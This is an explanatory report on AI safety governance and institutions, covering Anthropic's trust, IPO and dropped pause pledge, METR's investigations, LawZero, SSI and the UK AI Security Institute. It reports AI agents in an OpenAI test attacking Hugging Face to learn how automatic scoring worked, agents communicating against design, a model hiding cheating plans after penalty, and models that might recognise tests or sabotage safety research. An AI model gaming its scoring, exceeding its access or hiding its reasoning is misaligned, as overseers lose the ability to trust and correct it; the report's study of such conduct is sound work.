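Anthropic's first large backers came from the same circles that had funded the Singularity Institute. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, led a $580 million round in 2022. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said most of the $580 million came from effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong) who believed the company's safety promises.

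Much larger investors followed. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reported that Amazon holds close to 11 percent of the company and Google's parent, Alphabet, nearly 10 percent, both in non-voting shares. Alphabet therefore profits when Anthropic does well, even though it also owns DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors. On 20 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) completed its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion.

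### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company wanted more than this legal status. The law lets its directors protect the public, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Someone who has never dealt with Anthropic has no such power, even if its AI could seriously harm them.

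Anthropic therefore created a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan for the trust to elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US, and two leaders of health and development charities, Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah. Anthropic's board chose them after a year-long search. The trustees have since chosen new members themselves, in consultation with Anthropic.

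Shah still chaired the trust in October 2026. Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, had joined it, as had the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic later hired as its first chief global affairs officer. A rule against owning shares does not stop a trustee from hoping for a job at the company, though there is no sign that this prospect affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee.

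According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company's board had seven seats in early October 2026. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had four seats and had filled three, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth had been empty since May, leaving six directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

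The IPO gave the founders more power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it had to file before selling shares, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing | Yes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing most directors | No |
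| F | A company owned by the founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The seven founders together own roughly 9 percent of Anthropic, but their one Class F share lets them outvote all the other shareholders on general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

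Even the trust's majority may be less secure than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news report, says that the trust elects three directors on its own and nominates a seventh, who could break a tie. But nobody can appoint or remove the seventh without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, according to the report. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) confirms that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. If this is right, the trust can count on only three of the seven seats in a dispute with the founders.

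A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic included this "failsafe" because it considered the trust an experiment, though it expected the trustees to agree to most amendments. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, and so had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the IPO filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

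That gives the trust some protection from outside investors but much less from the people it is supposed to check. Mowshowitz thought the trustees looked well suited to governance but not to AI safety. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so its membership may matter more in ten years than it does now.

### Problems that small models do not have

Anthropic set out its reasons for working on frontier models in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The first is that the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human ability. Researchers who supervise only weak models are like a chess grandmaster checking a novice's moves, who easily spots the bad ones. They get no practice at the harder job of supervising a model more capable than they are, which is like a novice trying to spot a grandmaster's mistakes.

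Some safety methods also need a capable model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, so it must be able to understand them. In the debate method that DeepMind tested, the models must be able to construct an argument.

Anthropic was especially worried about a model that behaves well in every test. Such a model might be safe, or it might behave well only because it recognises the tests. Anthropic thought behaviour alone could hardly ever distinguish the two, so it made what it called a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings. The difficulty of interpreting good test results in this way does not arise with a small model that cannot recognise a test.

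But researchers have learned a good deal without frontier models. CHAI proved its off-switch theorem without using an AI model. Some of Anthropic's own examples also support this, since its staff first found understandable circuits in image-recognition models and then in small language models. Anthropic also planned to study deception by training it into models too weak to do harm, because the same experiment on a powerful model would be dangerous.

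Anthropic replies that large models differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways, so researchers have to check whether a result still holds as models grow. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments support this, since the method worked much better on some tasks than on others, and nobody could have safely predicted the results on one task from those on another. Researchers can often develop an idea on small models, but they need to test it on large ones before relying on it.

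### Access to a model without owning it

Anthropic concluded that safety research requires an institution that can work with large models and gives priority to safety. This does not mean the institution has to own the models. A company could let university researchers inspect and retrain a model on the company's machines, and a government could require it to do so. In the same 2023 essay, Anthropic said it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models, so it accepted that outsiders could do at least some of the work.

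Anthropic argued that research is not enough, because someone must also know how to build the results into real systems quickly. Suppose a university group finds a way to make a chatbot admit its mistakes more often. The developer may then discover that the method also makes the chatbot apologise for correct answers, and only the developer can fix the product before millions of people use it.

This is a good argument for having strong safety teams in every frontier company, but a weaker one for starting another frontier company, because OpenAI and DeepMind already had safety teams in 2021. The case for founding Anthropic also depended on the claim that the existing companies would not be careful enough. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team later gave that claim some support.

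Owning the model is still an advantage as long as companies decide how much access outsiders get. A law requiring access could remove much of that advantage without anyone building another frontier model.

### Whether Anthropic speeds up the race

Anthropic admitted in 2023 that safety-minded research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It argued that too much caution also had a drawback, because careful researchers would only ever study systems far behind the frontier. To limit the harm, it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable. It trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research and released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

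The delay probably put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company. The delay is good evidence that the founders meant what they said. But the policy restrained Anthropic only while its model was ahead of what the public could already use. Once other companies had caught up, Anthropic had to keep training larger models to stay at the frontier, and each new model gave its rivals a reason to hurry.

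Anthropic's plans have since become much more ambitious. In 2023 it warned that using AI to do AI research could make the transition to very powerful systems especially swift. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as putting this feedback loop at the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that rivals will win if Anthropic does not achieve it. He puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. It is hard to see how a company spending that much could avoid adding to the race.

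Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, made a related objection in his published notes on the 2023 essay. He found that it didn't discuss incentives, although Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have enormous reasons to go faster. He thought that if the company claimed it would resist those incentives, it owed readers a much longer explanation.

The trust is part of Anthropic's answer. The company has also warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if shareholders lose money in the near term. The founders have promised to give 80 percent of their wealth to charity, according to Head Topics. That gives them less reason to seek money for personal luxury, though a founder who wants to give away more also benefits from a higher share price. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor whom Head Topics quotes, expects the real test to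 come when the public benefit becomes costly.

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that if AI safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, its job would be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm, so that the world could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. It added that this situation might look safe until very powerful AI existed. This case would cost Anthropic the most, because it would have to conclude from faint and disputed signs that its main business should stop. A company worth $1.5 trillion should not be the only judge of that evidence.

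### Influence on other companies

Finally, Anthropic argues that a careful leading company can lead its rivals to be more careful too. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and says it must be commercially successful to take part. If a safer model is also more useful, customers will prefer it and competitors will copy the methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made chatbots both better behaved and easier to sell.

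Matuschak asked why other companies would take notice of safety work that Anthropic published. They have copied at least some of it. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. By 2025, a dozen companies had published or updated safety frameworks. Governments were also pressing companies to write such policies, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit. Companies are less likely to copy methods that cost money and that customers don't value.

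Alexander's essay, from about 2022, gives a different reason to want careful companies in front. He compared AI safety to a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belong to one friendly "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. Readers often asked him why safety advocates did not treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He answered that a shaming campaign would do the most damage to the companies most responsive to shame, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the less careful companies just behind them would take the lead.

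He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that the real choice might be between 2030 and 2060. Thirty extra years could produce a far better understanding of alignment, which might justify letting a worse company lead. The argument therefore depends on how much time a campaign would gain and how much worse the next company is, and nobody has measured either.

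Alexander also thought safety advocates had a lot to lose by ending their alliance with the companies, and he found the case for doing so "pretty slim". The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them the latest models, and hostility might turn ordinary AI researchers against AI safety. Yet he thought Anthropic would probably end up building the kind of thing it had warned about.

Alexander's reasoning works best against a campaign that slows one company and leaves the others alone. It is much weaker against rules that bind every company. He was willing to consider such rules, including ones that would let only three large companies research AGI, and only slowly. His main worry was that American law would not apply in China. MIRI's proposed international halt is meant to deal with this problem, though Alexander thought an agreement with China sounded very hard to get.

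### Whether safety researchers should take the jobs

In 2025 people worried about AI debated online whether to work at frontier companies. One participant argued that if alignment research can succeed inside such a company, the good a capable researcher does there will far outweigh the harm of speeding up the company's progress. The participant thought the critics were hiding their real claim, which was that companies will fail at alignment and nonprofits can succeed.

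A simple calculation shows why that claim matters so much. Suppose a researcher's work would be worth 10 units of safety if the company took it seriously, and that joining does 1 unit of harm by helping the company move faster. If there is a 50 percent chance that the company will take the work seriously, joining is worth

0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

At 5 percent it is worth −0.5, and the researcher should stay away. The units are invented, but two people who disagree only about the percentage could give opposite advice.

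One critic said that frontier companies were only pretending to try to solve alignment. The critic argued that their leaders would deny safety teams compute, data and staff, and would interfere when findings threatened profits or publicity, while a nonprofit might have little money but would spend it on the problem. A defender of the companies replied that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so they could hardly forbid employees to discuss it. The critic thought employees could discuss it until it got in the way of the company's goals.

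The defender's evidence is weak because signing a statement requires very little of the signer. OpenAI's refusal to give the Superalignment team its promised compute fits the critic's account well, but "pretending" is too strong a word, because both OpenAI and DeepMind have published useful safety research that counted against their own methods. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's IPO filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, which supports the critic. But Anthropic has elsewhere warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, which supports the defender.

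Their dispute rested on a technical disagreement. The defender expected successful alignment to look like ordinary work on neural networks, as Constitutional AI does, and thought theoretical approaches such as provably safe AI were almost certain to fail. The critic doubted that the methods that had created the problem would solve it, and suspected that people believed otherwise because it let them take well-paid, prestigious jobs without guilt. The defender had heard theorists accused of similar self-interest, since their view lets them avoid a very competitive field and do pleasant research at a nonprofit, but neither accusation helps settle which approach will work.

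### The pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic said it would soon promise to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and it made that promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy, it dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

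Alexander's essay is the best defence of the change. If Anthropic stops and less careful companies continue, those companies will build the same technology anyway. Anthropic would also lose the models, income and influence that it says its safety work depends on.

But every company can reason this way. If three companies were each a month apart, and each would pause only with a six-month lead, none of them would stop, even if all three believed their next model was unsafe. Under the old pledge at least one would have stopped, and its public refusal might have persuaded a government to look at the other two. The new rule allows a pause when Anthropic is comfortably ahead and has time to be careful anyway, but not in a close race, when safety is most likely to suffer.

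The change also counts against the theory of a race to the top, because competition weakened the careful company's standards. Rivals that copy Anthropic's good policies may copy this one too. Anthropic did at least change its policy openly.

Anthropic's position since then has been that the whole industry should slow down together. Mowshowitz found in the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own, but will carry out the rest of its plan for pacing AI progress only if other companies join. This may be a realistic view of what one company can do. It is also a concession that being at the frontier has not given Anthropic enough influence to make the frontier safe, and that it needs rules from outside the company.

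### Automated safety researchers

The owners of the best models may soon have another advantage because their models can do the research. In 2023 Anthropic hoped that better-behaved systems would help with alignment research, and it believed that people would need AI's help to supervise very capable models adequately. OpenAI planned the Superalignment team's work around the same idea.

Such help would matter a lot in a field that has always been short of people. But an agent can't start work on a failure until somebody identifies it. In 2023 Anthropic worried about a model that recognises tests and behaves as its testers want, and people might never identify that failure.

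Trying to fix a model can also hide the fault. When OpenAI's researchers penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat, it learned to hide the plans and kept cheating. An automated researcher whose task is to lower a score could hide another model's faults by accident, or on purpose if it is misaligned itself. As these agents improve, people will find it harder to judge their work.

Automation of this kind would help some outsiders. A university or charity that can't match a frontier company's salaries could rent a hundred agents for a month, and a small organisation might gain more from them than a company that already employs hundreds of safety researchers. But the company that develops the agents can use its newest model before anyone else, run it without paying retail prices, and decide what customers may do with it. It can also let the agents retrain the model they are studying,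 which ordinary customers usually can't do. If agents come to do most alignment research, the companies' advantage will depend less on their staff and more on their control of models and compute.

The same agents can work on making AI more capable, which Mowshowitz describes as the centre of Anthropic's business plan. Their owner decides how to divide their time. A company that assigns most of its agents to building the next model could produce more safety research than all universities combined and still fall further behind on safety.

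## Independent nonprofits since 2021: METR and LawZero

Frontier AI companies largely decide for themselves how hard to look for faults in their models and how much to tell the public. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that examines those models from outside and studies whether companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It began as ARC Evals, a team that Elizabeth Barnes led inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. According to *Updates*, METR's list of announcements, the team said in September 2023 that it would leave the centre, and it became a separate charity that December.

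### Who pays METR and what it refuses

Donors supply nearly all of METR's money. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, the conference organisation. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR shared the award with RAND, which focuses on how people might misuse AI, while METR focuses on what AI agents can do on their own. Later supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, and the European AI Office pays for some technical advice. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments, ten times what MIRI spent in 2025.

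METR accepts no money from AI companies, and its *Featured Research* adds that it takes no payment for assessing the risks of their models. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Earlier, Elizabeth Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. The stricter rule makes sense, since many of these employees own shares whose value could fall after a bad report.

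But METR does accept free use of the companies' models, and Barnes listed this among its conflicting incentives. Free use can't pay salaries, but METR needs it for much of its work, and each company can withdraw it.

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, which were not available to ordinary customers, and to their raw "chains of thought", the written steps in which a model works through a problem.

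METR has criticised a company that gives it this kind of access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and other faults. It also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of AI research speeding up substantially at an early stage. The review is good evidence that free access has not stopped METR from criticising a company that provides it, although Anthropic had agreed to the review and could refuse the next one.

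### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. METR's investigation of the attack is the most detailed public example so far of what outsiders can learn about a failure inside a frontier company.

OpenAI voluntarily brought in METR while its own inquiry was still running. The two sides agreed terms on 29 July, a day after METR published its view of what such an investigation would need. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. OpenAI did not pay for it, but gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

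The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. On that first visit they worked from about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more material. By the end they had spent six days there and had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

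To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. The check was sensible because it did not depend on OpenAI's word that the records were complete. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and trust OpenAI's account of how it had collected it. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either.

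The three investigators could not read that much text in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read most of it. Some of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators caught their AI assistants making errors, thought they were often too charitable to the agents, and could not rule out that they had lied. They judged that they could not have done the work in time without the assistants.

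Redwood Research's copy of the report lists the seven questions OpenAI had agreed to. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed for such cases, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes would help. According to The Decoder, METR had estimated that a full investigation covering root causes could take weeks or months.

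OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. METR secured the right to say whether the removals mattered, and it states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. This helps readers who trust METR, but nobody outside the two organizations can verify it.

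The report corrected OpenAI's first account on at least one important point. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI had said that the agents went after Hugging Face because they thought it might host solutions to the test. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, and less to steal answers. A company can deal with the theft of answers by storing them more carefully, but agents that try to defeat the scoring might do so on almost any automatically scored task. METR also reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

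METR disclosed in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though METR stood by its substantive conclusions. Aircraft accident investigators do not have to worry that airlines will decline to report crashes. One online critic wanted AI investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as America's transport safety board, by law if necessary.

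The limits on scope soon looked more important. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". METR had not been free to investigate whether the July behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The state has not yet proved its claim, but a court can order OpenAI to produce records, whereas METR can only ask for them.

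### Evaluators who work inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Anthropic would give outside "embedded evaluators" roughly the same access as employees, so they could watch models in training, talk to staff and see how the company reached its decisions. Testing a finished model can show that it misbehaves, but an evaluator who has watched its development may also be able to say why, and whether the company ignored a warning. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which they promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

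Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture fails that test. It may still do careful work, but a harsh report could lose it other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract.

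METR got better terms in October. Anthropic agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, according to the Italian news report *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, published by Punto Informatico. Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything, apart from users' data, legal matters and the design of the models. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't forbid this, but it can ask METR to black out information in categories the two have defined in advance. That power over publication is narrower than the one OpenAI had in August.

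Anthropic had compared its six evaluators to bank examiners, but six may not be enough. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Small teams have still found real faults. One METR employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents during three weeks there early in 2026, and a pair from METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI. A small team can therefore show that a safeguard fails, but it can't give much assurance about the parts of the company it didn't examine.

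OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, employees who saw colleagues dismissed will probably be more reluctant to tell evaluators anything awkward, and candid conversation was one of the main expected benefits of embedding.

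On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. The terms below come mainly from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
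| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | It covers only that run at first |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It has six weeks and can't publish results on models OpenAI keeps internal |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, can speak only to certain people, and will not check whether the company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presented the agreements as the first phase and as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

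The episode is a useful test of Anthropic's "race to the top". Amodei says in a December follow-up to his essay, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that rivals often adopt a responsible practice after job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. OpenAI copied the promise quickly but has been slower to copy the access, which is harder for candidates and the public to see.

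The science of testing is also weak, so even an independent evaluator with full access could approve a dangerous model in good faith. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to be sure test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford who studies the subject, said that evaluations get less accurate as systems become more complex, because groups of agents add many more sources of variation.

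### LawZero and an AI without goals

METR studies the AI that companies have chosen to build, but Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks they are building the wrong kind. He founded LawZero in June 2025 to develop an alternative. He made it a nonprofit to protect it from commercial and government pressure, since companies competing to sell AI agents have little reason to spend heavily on a system designed not to be an agent. LawZero began with more than a dozen researchers. Donors including Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences gave it about $30 million to start, whereas Anthropic had raised 19 times as much in a single funding round in 2022.

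Bengio calls his design Scientist AI. It is meant to estimate what is true without wanting anything to happen. One part of the system proposes theories that could explain the data and judges how probable each theory is. Another part answers questions by consulting all of the theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones. For a question about whether some action would cause harm, the calculation is

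P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true),

where Σ means adding up the result for every theory.

Suppose a company's agent wants to change the settings of a water treatment plant. The Scientist AI gives a 90 percent probability to a theory on which the change has a 0.1 percent chance of poisoning anyone, and a 10 percent probability to a theory on which the chance is 60 percent. The overall risk is

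0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 6.1 percent.

If the company's limit is 1 percent, the Scientist AI blocks the change. A system that used only the most probable theory would have allowed it. As a guardrail on someone else's agent, the Scientist AI never has to choose actions of its own.

This is close to the "tool" that Karnofsky recommended to the Singularity Institute in 2012. Yudkowsky worried about how such an adviser would select what to tell people. That matters little when the question is as narrow as the probability of harm, but more when someone asks for a research plan. The guardrail is a fair answer to Muehlhauser's objection that somebody will build agents anyway, since it is meant to make those agents safer.

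Scale is a harder problem for a charity. Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it checks, because a weaker one could miss the harm in a clever plan. LawZero's starting budget could not pay for a model that capable. It planned to use models that anyone can download to show that the method works, and then to persuade donors, governments or companies to support stronger versions. LawZero started with a design and some theory, and nobody will know whether the guardrail is practical until somebody builds a Scientist AI that can keep up with frontier agents. If a company builds that version, LawZero will have set the direction of the research but will not control how the company uses the result.

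### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever also wanted to escape commercial pressure, but he founded a company, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), after leaving OpenAI in 2024. The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute* describes SSI as a safety-focused startup. SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 investors had put in about $3 billion, a hundred times what LawZero started with.

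SSI thus solved the problem of funding much better than any charity in the field. Because it has no customers, its researchers don't have to rush to meet product launches. But its investors still expect an eventual return, and they will get one only if SSI builds the kind of AI that most worries people in this field. The plan also gives outsiders no product to test along the way. It resembles the Singularity Institute's plan in 2000 to build the AI itself, and Karnofsky's criticism of projects that avoid intermediate tests applies to it too. Sutskever seems to partly accept this concern. In a November 2025 interview, he said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people can see what it does.

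### Whether the field needs more organisations

Most of these groups are small and new. Marius Hobbhahn argued for creating many more in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He had recently co-founded Apollo Research, and admitted that this made him biased. His main evidence was that existing groups were turning away many good applicants. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as jobs, depending on how much training employers would give them, but said he had no solid method for this estimate.

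Hobbhahn also compared the field with the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000. If alignment is as hard as either, its 100 to 500 full-time workers would have to increase about a thousandfold. Over 15 years, that means tenfold growth every five years. Hobbhahn expected powerful AI sooner and preferred tenfold growth every two years, which would reach the same size in six years. He doubted that a handful of existing groups could expand that fast. The comparison is loose, because most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran factories, and nobody knows how many researchers alignment needs.

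Ben West, a commenter, thought that people able to found an organisation would probably do more good as managers in an existing one. He said that large organisations usually grow by about the same percentage as small ones. If each grows by 10 percent, a group of 500 adds 50 people while a group of 10 adds one. Hobbhahn replied that it depends on whether the founder's ideas fit an existing organisation, and he agreed that most people should stay where they are. He responded to the worry that a new safety group might turn into another AI company by saying that any group with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train a model near the frontier.

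Lack of money was the more immediate obstacle. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, said that the Center for AI Safety had stopped hiring because it lacked funds and that FAR.AI could afford only one more engineer. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy and later joined METR, replied that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, but that she was the only person there who worked mainly on grants for technical research. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding their training. A field with one main donor can therefore run short of money because that donor has too few staff to read applications.

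AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, wants founders to go to investors instead. It argues that investors have far more money than donors, that companies quickly learn from customers whether their products work, and that customers who want reliable AI will pay for good alignment research. AE Studio has a financial interest in this argument, since it sells consulting and hopes to launch alignment startups. The argument is strongest for products whose success a customer can see, such as software that detects when an agent has deleted the wrong files. Customers can't easily tell whether a method will still work on a much more capable model, so the market may reward methods that fail later. AE Studio takes this risk seriously but thinks researchers could often detect such a failure and learn from it.

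Others fear that safety startups would help make AI more powerful. AE Studio replies that so many people already work on advancing AI that a few more would hardly matter. In its survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers, about 70 percent rejected the view that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities. The survey measured opinion in the field, not the size of the risk, and many of those researchers do this kind of work themselves.

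Both arguments apply less to evaluators' dependence on the companies they examine, a problem that the events of 2026 have made more pressing. More evaluators could examine more of a company's work and catch one another's mistakes. But as long as a company chooses its own evaluators, having more to choose from also makes it easier to pick the least troublesome. For-profit evaluators have a further difficulty, because the few companies that own frontier models are among their most valuable potential customers and sometimes might acquire them. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

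## Government as funder and researcher: the UK AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. In November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute's main job is to test the most capable models, and DSIT put the number tested at more than 30 in its annual report for 2025–26.

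The institute has hired people whom frontier companies also wanted. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a web page for grant applicants, it has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. It offers them computing resources, priority access to top models and a structure meant to let them "operate like a startup". Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind, became its chief scientist. One reason he gave in *Why I joined AISI* was that coordination is important and under-resourced. But Nitarshan Rajkumar, a founding member, left the year after the institute opened, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

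### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech. Soon afterwards the institute opened a £5 million fund for research on AI misuse and the protection of critical systems, with grants of up to £200,000 (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). The encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* lists Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director in early 2026.

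The institute's alignment work grew after it took its new name. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models working as research assistants in a simulated frontier company would try to sabotage safety research. When asked to tell records of these tests from records of real use, the models did little better than chance, which makes it less likely that they were behaving well only because they recognised a test. But the researchers admitted that they could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of getting away with it.

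### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

The institute also funds outside alignment research. The research agenda *UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes a plan to sketch an argument that would show an AI is safe, look for gaps in it, and turn each gap into a problem that experts in an existing field could recognise. The institute would then fund experts who were not yet working on alignment.

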